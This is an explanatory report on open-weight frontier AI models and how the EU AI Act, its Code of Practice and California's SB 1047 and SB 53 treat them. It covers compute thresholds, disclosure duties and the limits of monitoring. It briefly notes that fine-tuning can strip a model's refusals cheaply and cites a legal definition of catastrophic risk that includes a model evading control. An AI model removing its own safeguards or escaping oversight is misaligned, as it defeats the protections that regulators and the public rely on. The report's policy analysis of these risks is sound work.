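# Open-weight frontier models and the transparency goals of AI legislation

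## What open-weight release reveals and what transparency laws ask for

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have released open-weight language models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles.

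Legislators have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Many of the resulting laws, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, require developers to disclose information about themselves or their models to the public, a regulator or other companies. Some laws and bills also aim to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon. Publishing a model's weights can affect both transparency and the spread of these capabilities.

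Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users through its own service on 16 July 2026. Outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Eleven days later Moonshot published the weights, and anyone with enough hardware could do all three. Whether this achieved the purpose of a transparency law, and whether it defeated the purpose of a law that restricts dangerous capabilities, depends on what the weights contain and which facts legislators wanted.

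### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture fixes their order, and the weights, also called parameters, are the multipliers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens, to predict the text better. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*).

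Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, with new examples chosen for a purpose. It takes far less computing than the original training. It can teach a model a regional language or hospital vocabulary, but it can also teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) single out the weights as the component that matters most for governance because whoever holds them can repurpose the model.

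Only the developer of a closed model has its weights. Users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and they can fine-tune the model only if the developer allows it and on its terms. Users of an open-weight model can have the weights themselves. But the weights are the end product of a long process, and most developers who publish them withhold the training data and much of the code. A fully open release also includes the code, along with the training data or at least a detailed account of it.

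The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It starts from the freedoms to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it. To grant those freedoms, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". As a compromise, the developer may withhold the data itself but must describe all of it, including what cannot be shared, and list where others can get the public and purchasable parts. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition applies the same conditions to weights on their own, so a bare weights file does not count as "Open Source weights", however permissive its licence.

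K3 would also fail on its licence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison also credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source", a distinction many other developers do not make.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, sorts releases by degree. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two properties that the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is how many of the pieces of a model's development the developer releases. Openness is whether the licences on those pieces let others use them freely. The resulting specification, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), lists 17 components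 and arranges them in three classes:

- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Outsiders can use the model, fine-tune it and build products on it.
- **Class II, Open Tooling Model:** all of that plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data. Outsiders can now follow the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims.
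- **Class I, Open Science Model:** all of that plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. Outsiders can audit the model end to end and reproduce something similar.

Even the lowest class requires much more than weights. Checking claims and auditing the process, the abilities a regulator would care about most, become possible only with Classes II and I. Class I also requires the datasets themselves, whereas the Open Source Initiative accepts a description of them.

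### Four things a law may want disclosed

"Transparency" in these laws covers at least four things: how a model was made, what it can do, how its developer manages risk, and how people use it after release. Publishing the weights helps outsiders a lot in learning what the model can do, a little in learning how it was made, and not at all in learning how its developer manages risk. It also makes it harder for everyone, including the developer, to see how people use the model.

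| What a law may want disclosed | Do the weights supply it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer made the model | In small part: architecture and size, but not the data, the amount of training or the choices behind them | Documentation, data or a full description of it, training code |
| What the model can do | Indirectly: anyone with the hardware can test it | Testers, computing power, and the developer's own results for the time before release |
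| How the developer manages risk | No | The developer's risk plans, test records and incident reports |
| How people use the model after release | No, and the developer loses its own view too | Reports from hosting companies, downstream developers and victims |

An engineer can tell from K3's files that the model has 93 layers and that each token passes through 16 of its 896 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training. But the engineer can't tell from the files how many tokens Moonshot trained it on, which websites or books they came from, or whether copyrighted works were among them. Such information can remain undisclosed long after release. The weights of Grok-1, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, have been public since March 2024, but in February 2026 a tracker that Eric Tramel maintains still listed its number of training tokens as undisclosed.

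The weights reveal much more about capability. They let outsiders test what the model can do without the developer's permission, as often as they like and under conditions they choose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, count this among the main benefits of openness. Researchers can compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and testers can attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would have. Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce the training from weights alone.

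A model's weights reveal almost nothing about how its developer manages risk. Someone who downloads a model may notice that it declines to discuss nerve agents and infer that the developer probably trained it to decline. They cannot learn whether the developer tested the model's ability to help with chemical weapons before release, what result would have stopped the release, or who had the authority to stop it. Several laws call for developers to publish this kind of information in a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

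Use after release is harder to observe for an open model than for a closed one. A company that runs its model as a service receives every request, so it can count requests, look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer monitor deployments or attribute misuse to its source. The public then learns about uses piecemeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its own agent, and that the laboratory Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model called Inkling. DoorDash's technology chief mentioned the company's use of another Kimi version in a social-media post. No register of such uses exists, and Moonshot could not keep a complete one.

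### Why nobody can reverse a release

Developers of closed models can withdraw them, patch them or cut off a customer because every use passes through their servers. Downloaded weights can run offline, they do not expire, and every copy is as good as the original. If the developer deletes the download page, existing copies remain. According to Willison, seven hosting companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, on the day its weights came out. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close an open one.

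The developer still has two weaker forms of control. It can publish a corrected version, which helps only those who install it, and it can sue over breaches of the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that legal action is much of a deterrent, and cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

The size of frontier models limits who can run them for now, but it doesn't make their release reversible. K3's weights take up roughly four bits each, so the whole model is about 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes a cluster of expensive processors, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But people without those resources can keep a copy until hardware is cheaper.

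Open release is also valuable because the developer cannot later withdraw access to the model. A research group that builds on an open model in 2026 can rerun the same experiment on it in 2030, and a clinic that runs one on its own machines does not depend on a vendor to keep it in service. White and colleagues list the inability to rescind access among the properties of open models that bring both benefits and risks.

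Open-weight releases pose a timing problem for regulators, because outsiders can examine the weights only after a release that cannot be undone. What they find can inform decisions about later releases, but it comes too late to affect that one. K3 partly avoided this problem because Moonshot offered it only as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights. Outsiders could test its behaviour during that time, though they could not fine-tune it to find out what it could do without its refusals. Whether a release defeats a law against the spread of dangerous capabilities therefore depends on what the model can do when the weights are published and what others can later add to it.

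### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Most legislators chose which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which triggers extra duties. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to measure it. One multiplies the number of processors by their running time and the speed they achieved, which takes records that outsiders rarely have. The other works from the model itself:

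C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion.

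For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two models in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the calculation is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24. The table compares this with the figures for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, for an earlier Kimi model from the report *Kimi K2* (2025), and for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama from its parameter count and the size of its dataset. Llama is not a mixture of experts, so all its weights are active.

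| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion (implied by Epoch AI's estimate) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, by 3% | No |

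V4-Pro's estimated training computation is only 3% below the European threshold, which is too thin a margin to rely on. The estimate covers only the main training run. Afterwards, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the deployed model's weights, with exclusions only on stated criteria. Under that rule, V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. Inspecting the weights cannot settle how much of the specialists' own training should count, because that is an accounting question.

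K3 is a similar example for the other input, the number of training tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, it passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. It would fall just short if Moonshot had used the 15.5 trillion tokens it used for K2, and would reach twice the threshold with V4-Pro's 33 trillion. The weights file gives the exact parameter count but not the token count, so even whether a law applies to an open-weight model can depend on a number that only the developer has. When developers withhold it, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

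The larger difficulty is that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. Llama 3.1 405B took about 15 times as much compute to train as V4-Flash. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash at its highest reasoning effort performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks, though it lags on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. The European threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, but not V4-Flash, a far stronger model from 2026. The base model of DeepSeek's next release, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), activates at most 16 billion parameters and matches V4-Pro's base model, which activates 49 billion. If both were trained on the same amount of data, the newer model reached the same performance with a third of the compute or less.

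Part of the explanation is that training methods keep improving. Erben and colleagues add that developers now get capability from sources that a count of training operations captures poorly, such as data generated by other models (as in Inkling's use of Kimi K2.5) and longer reasoning when the model is used. V4-Flash matches the larger V4-Pro on reasoning when it is allowed to think for longer, and whoever runs an open-weight model sets that limit. Scarce compute is another reason. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company focused on efficiency because it lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", Fortune reported. The largest training run on record, for xAI's closed model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. That is some 50 times V4-Pro's figure, but the capability gap between the best open and closed models is nowhere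 near that large.

Erben and colleagues still defend compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it rises with spending, which keeps small developers out of scope. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to measure a fixed level of ability. Changing the threshold would not make compute a reliable measure of ability. To cover V4-Flash, the EU would have to lower its threshold to a quarter of the present figure, which would also include Alibaba's Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 72B, two much weaker models from 2024 that Epoch AI estimates at 3.0 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

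## What the EU AI Act requires of open-weight models

The EU AI Act places one set of duties on developers of any general-purpose AI model and a heavier set on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Releasing a model openly exempts its developer from some of the first set of duties but none of the second. A model usually counts as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, as may be true of both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and K3.

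Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as putting the model on the market, and the provider is then the developer, not the company that runs the repository.

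The Act applies regardless of where the developer is based. Moonshot or DeepSeek could stay out of scope only by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If they did, any company that built the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider in their place.

### Four duties, two of them waived

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

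- **(a)** write and update technical documentation, covering the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models;
- **(b)** give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
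- **(c)** adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- **(d)** publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on the AI Office's template.

Only (d) has to result in a public document. The documentation in (a) goes to regulators and the information in (b) to business customers.

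The article's second paragraph exempts open models from "the obligations set out in paragraph 1, points (a) and (b)". To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and make public its parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and usage. Points (c) and (d) still apply, so even a developer that publishes its weights under the most permissive licence must have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Article 54 similarly exempts qualifying developers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it.

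| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
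| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, give the legislators' reasons. According to recital 102, as the European Commission quotes it, models released in this way "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". But the legislators recognised that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so (c) and (d) still apply.

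By the same reasoning, the Act should have kept part of (a) for open-weight models. The weights replace some of the waived documentation, such as the description of the architecture, but not the account of the training process or the results of the developer's own tests. Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also includes the computing resources used in training. An open-weight developer just under the threshold is therefore exempt from documenting the figure that keeps it there. The guidelines partly close this gap, since under them every developer should estimate its compute before training, track it, and record the assumptions behind the estimate. Exempt developers must also cooperate with regulators who ask, but the public has no right to the figure.

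The exemption requires less than even the Linux Foundation's lowest class of openness, and far less than the Open Source Initiative's definition. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to integrate it. A decent model card would supply all of this.

### Licences and payment

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption because of their licences. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the European Commission considers a model ineligible if any of these rights is missing. Its examples of disqualifying terms include research-only use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses.

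K3 fails this test because its licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot must therefore meet all four duties for K3 and appoint a representative in the EU, even if K3's training compute turns out to be below 10^25 FLOP.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The guidelines treat a model as paid if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if users can reach it only through a platform that charges them or shows them advertisements. Demanding personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. A developer may still sell optional support or premium versions alongside the free weights, which seems to allow a paid hosting service like those many open-weight developers run.

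Two of the guidelines' allowances concern safety. A developer may verify the identity of users before they download a model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. This lets the developer release a dangerous model openly and keep some control over who holds it, but the control is limited because the licence must also permit redistribution. A verified user may therefore lawfully pass the weights to unverified people. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow such restrictions, because it requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

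### Where the exemption ends

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses the compute threshold is only presumed to have them, and the Commission can amend the threshold.

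The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Legislators waived paperwork on the theory that an open model is already transparent, but the extra duties for systemic-risk models exist to prevent harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a permissive licence does not make a model less capable of causing it. Recital 112 treats early notice as especially important for open releases, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the model is public.

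A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission wants them to estimate how much they will use, and notify it if necessary, before the run begins. The Commission should therefore learn about a planned open-weight model while the developer can still change its plans.

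The developer may argue that its model does not belong in the category, but it bears the burden of proof. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, not on safeguards the developer has built or plans to build. Under the guidelines, a model belongs in the category only if it is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. Meta could therefore argue that Llama 3.1 405B no longer qualifies, even though it is above the threshold. The Commission could also designate V4-Flash, which is much stronger than Llama 3.1 405B but took about a fifteenth of the compute. A developer must wait at least six months after a designation before asking for reassessment.

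The guidelines also settle part of the question of which compute counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose main training run fell 3% short of the threshold. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate non-public training data and data they later discarded. But they need not count the training of "parent" models whose behaviour a new model learns to imitate, and DeepSeek's specialist models appear to fit that description. On this reading, V4-Pro exceeds the threshold only if the later stages of its own training, and generating the text for them, used more than about 3 × 10^23 operations, the equivalent of training it on another trillion tokens. The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, ten times V4-Pro's margin, so a developer could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

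Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). They must also "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Finally, they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

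### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, but the Act contains no rule for who is responsible for the modified version. The European Commission has supplied one. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant for its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

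To become the provider of a modified V4-Pro, a company would have to use about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the original model's training compute. That is more than DeepSeek used for V4-Flash's main training run or Moonshot used for Kimi K2's. Fine-tuning V4-Pro on a billion tokens, a large dataset for the purpose, takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eleven-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it forward-looking. A spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making only small modifications should not bear all of the Act's burdens.

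The one-third compute threshold suits a hospital that teaches a model its own vocabulary, but it works badly for modifications that remove safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can greatly change its risk while using very little compute. The Commission could still treat whoever removes the safeguards as a provider, since the threshold is only an indicator and the underlying principle refers to systemic risk. But it justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and has to plan for them.

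A second difficulty arises when the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. The test then becomes a third of the legal threshold that applies, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. If DeepSeek had not disclosed V4-Pro's token count, and the model counted as one without systemic risk, a modifier would become a provider after using about a hundredth of the compute that the ordinary test allows. An open-weight developer that does not disclose its compute can therefore create duties for the companies that build on its model, and the exemption from (b) means that it does not have to give them the figure.

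A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the new version does too, and the modifier also takes on the duties of Article 55. The Act largely leaves open whether hosts and smaller modifiers should have duties of their own.

### How the Code of Practice treats downloadable models

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code written by independent experts explains how to meet them. Providers that sign the code have a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not must explain to the AI Office how else they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

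The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for the information required under (a) and (b). The form marks which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for downstream companies. Providers who qualify for the open-source exemption do not need to fill it in. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and treats models with downloadable parameters differently in several places.

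Signatories to the code must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the parameters is one accepted way to do this, but publishing only the finished model would not meet the second requirement if the developer also has a version without refusals. Monitoring expectations are lighter for open-weight models, because the code's suggestion that developers monitor aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning, is aimed at models whose parameters are not available for download.

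The code is more demanding on safeguards. It requires them to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A refusal that users can remove by fine-tuning may therefore be adequate in a closed model but not in an open one. The code suggests measures such as withholding the parameters at first and widening access in stages. Moonshot's release of K3 was staged in this way, with service-only access for the first eleven days, though that left little time to learn anything and act on it.

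Signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised release, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. The duty also ends for any model once its own parameters are public. The exemption has some logic, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free. It also means that the release of a stronger open model removes the duty to protect weaker closed ones. If Epoch AI's index were the measure, the commitment would lapse for a leading closed model about four months after release on average, when an open model overtook it. The exemption's wording does not require a comparison skill by skill, so a closed model that is weaker overall could be exempt even if it is better at designing proteins or finding software flaws.

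Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported that July, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, so the code's detailed commitments did not then bind the companies behind the strongest open-weight models. They must still comply with the Act itself.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

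The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers Llama 3.1 and Grok-1 but not V4-Pro and K3, which came out later.

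According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and plans to use its formal powers if those fail. The Office may have no one to talk to when a developer in Beijing qualifies for the open-source exemption, because that developer has no duty to appoint a representative in the EU. A fine may also be hard to collect if the developer earns nothing in the EU.

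The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models continue. But the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, affects open releases in two other ways.

Two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. They cover systems built for the purpose, and also systems that can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital names open-source releases as an example. Legislators have thus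 accepted that a developer who no longer controls a system cannot correct misuse in the same way as one who hosts it. They have not settled whether fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing requests, which takes modest skill and little money, is a "significant technical modification". If it is, an open-weight developer is responsible only for what its system does as released.

The second is a duty to cooperate. The company behind a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing what information and technical help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is hard to see how Moonshot could sign an agreement with every company that downloads K3 and builds a hiring tool on it. Legislators have until December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules take effect, to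 clarify how the duty applies in such cases.

### Meeting the duties after publication

Article 55 still applies after a model's weights are released. The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development, availability on the market and use, and expects providers to keep assessing and mitigating its risks during all of these stages. Only some of this is feasible for an open-weight model.

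Open-weight developers can monitor their models, but only weakly. The code calls for "appropriate" monitoring, and many of its examples don't require control over the model: user feedback, bug bounties, public leaderboards, dialogue with affected groups, and searches of malware collections, software repositories and forums. Developers that run their own service must also monitor the model there. An open-weight developer could do all of this and comply with the text. But it would mostly see users with nothing to hide, since anyone planning an attack can run a private copy, and it could infer little about the amount of misuse from a lack of reports.

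A developer can report only the serious incidents it learns about. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, or major disruption of critical infrastructure to which the model contributed. The deadline for reporting incidents that affect critical infrastructure is two days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. With an open model, the evidence is held by a hosting company or on the attacker's own machine. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for all models, noting that relevant information "is often dispersed" and may be gone by the time the provider hears of the incident. They propose setting up record-keeping in advance, which works for requests that pass through the developer's servers but can't capture the use of downloaded weights offline.

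The Act requires providers to submit "possible corrective measures" along with the report. For an open-weight model, these are limited to releasing a corrected version, issuing a warning, or changing the licence for future users. The developer of a closed model can also quickly tighten its input and output filters, but filters for an open-weight model protect only those who choose to run them.

EU product law distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawing a product means ceasing to supply it, which a developer can do by deleting the model's download page and closing its service. Recalling a product means getting it back from the people who have it or disabling it in their hands, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. The Commission could press hosting companies that operate in Europe to stop offering a model, but it cannot reach copies on private hard drives. A recall order would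 oblige the provider of an open-weight model to try, and the attempt would remove the model mainly from law-abiding users.

The obligations that apply before publication therefore matter most. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must complete a full risk assessment and send the AI Office a report. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they do not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. The report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning pushed to show everything it can do. The safety margin must allow for people circumventing or deactivating safeguards. Read strictly, these provisions require a developer planning to publish weights to show that the model would be acceptably safe even after someone removed its refusals.

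## What American and Chinese rules require of open-weight models

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so its binding rules come from the states, above all California. California's frontier law has no exemption for open-weight models, but it hardly affects them because its threshold is 10^26 training operations. Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K2 and both DeepSeek-V4 models fall below that, and Kimi K3 would reach it only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Chinese regulators focus first on the service a company offers to the public, regardless of how much compute the model's training used.

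### SB 1047 and the duty to shut a model down

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have restricted what developers could release and required them to disclose information. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than 100 million dollars to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

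Supporters of open models attacked the bill because a developer cannot shut down weights that other people have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could switch off. The final text did not justify that fear, because it limited the shutdown duty to training runs and to models and copies that the developer controlled. A company could have published its weights and kept the ability to shut down only the copies on its own servers.

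The rules on modified copies were a more serious problem for open releases. Developers had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" caused critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the compute of V4-Pro's main training run, so the original developer would have shared responsibility for practically every modified version. Meta objected that no developer could foresee or control what others did with a published model. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate the applications.

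This objection is persuasive for modifications that add knowledge the original model never had. It is weaker for fine-tuning that only removes refusals, because a developer can do the same fine-tuning before release and test the result. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, but a developer could not have known in advance how much testing a court would consider reasonable.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, criticising the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. V4-Flash supports his point because it outperforms models that took many times more compute to train.

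Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have since revived the idea of a shutdown duty in Congress. Their AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if it cost over $100 million to train and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers who give their weights away would seldom meet the revenue condition, so the bill would avoid SB 1047's conflict with open release mainly by not covering open releases.

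### How California turned to disclosure

After the veto, an expert group that Newsom had convened wrote a report on frontier AI. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built his next bill, SB 53, around its findings. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 imposes no shutdown duty and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Developers may decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but the largest must publish how they decide and follow what they publish.

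California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, including affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. The basic report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. An ordinary model card would cover most of this. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,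 or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they set danger thresholds, test models against them and decide whether to release a model. The framework must cover the risks from models they use only internally, and every three months they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

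California's act gives open-weight developers no exemption, which is consistent with the goal of transparency because the frameworks and risk summaries contain information that a model's weights can't supply. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing the weights.

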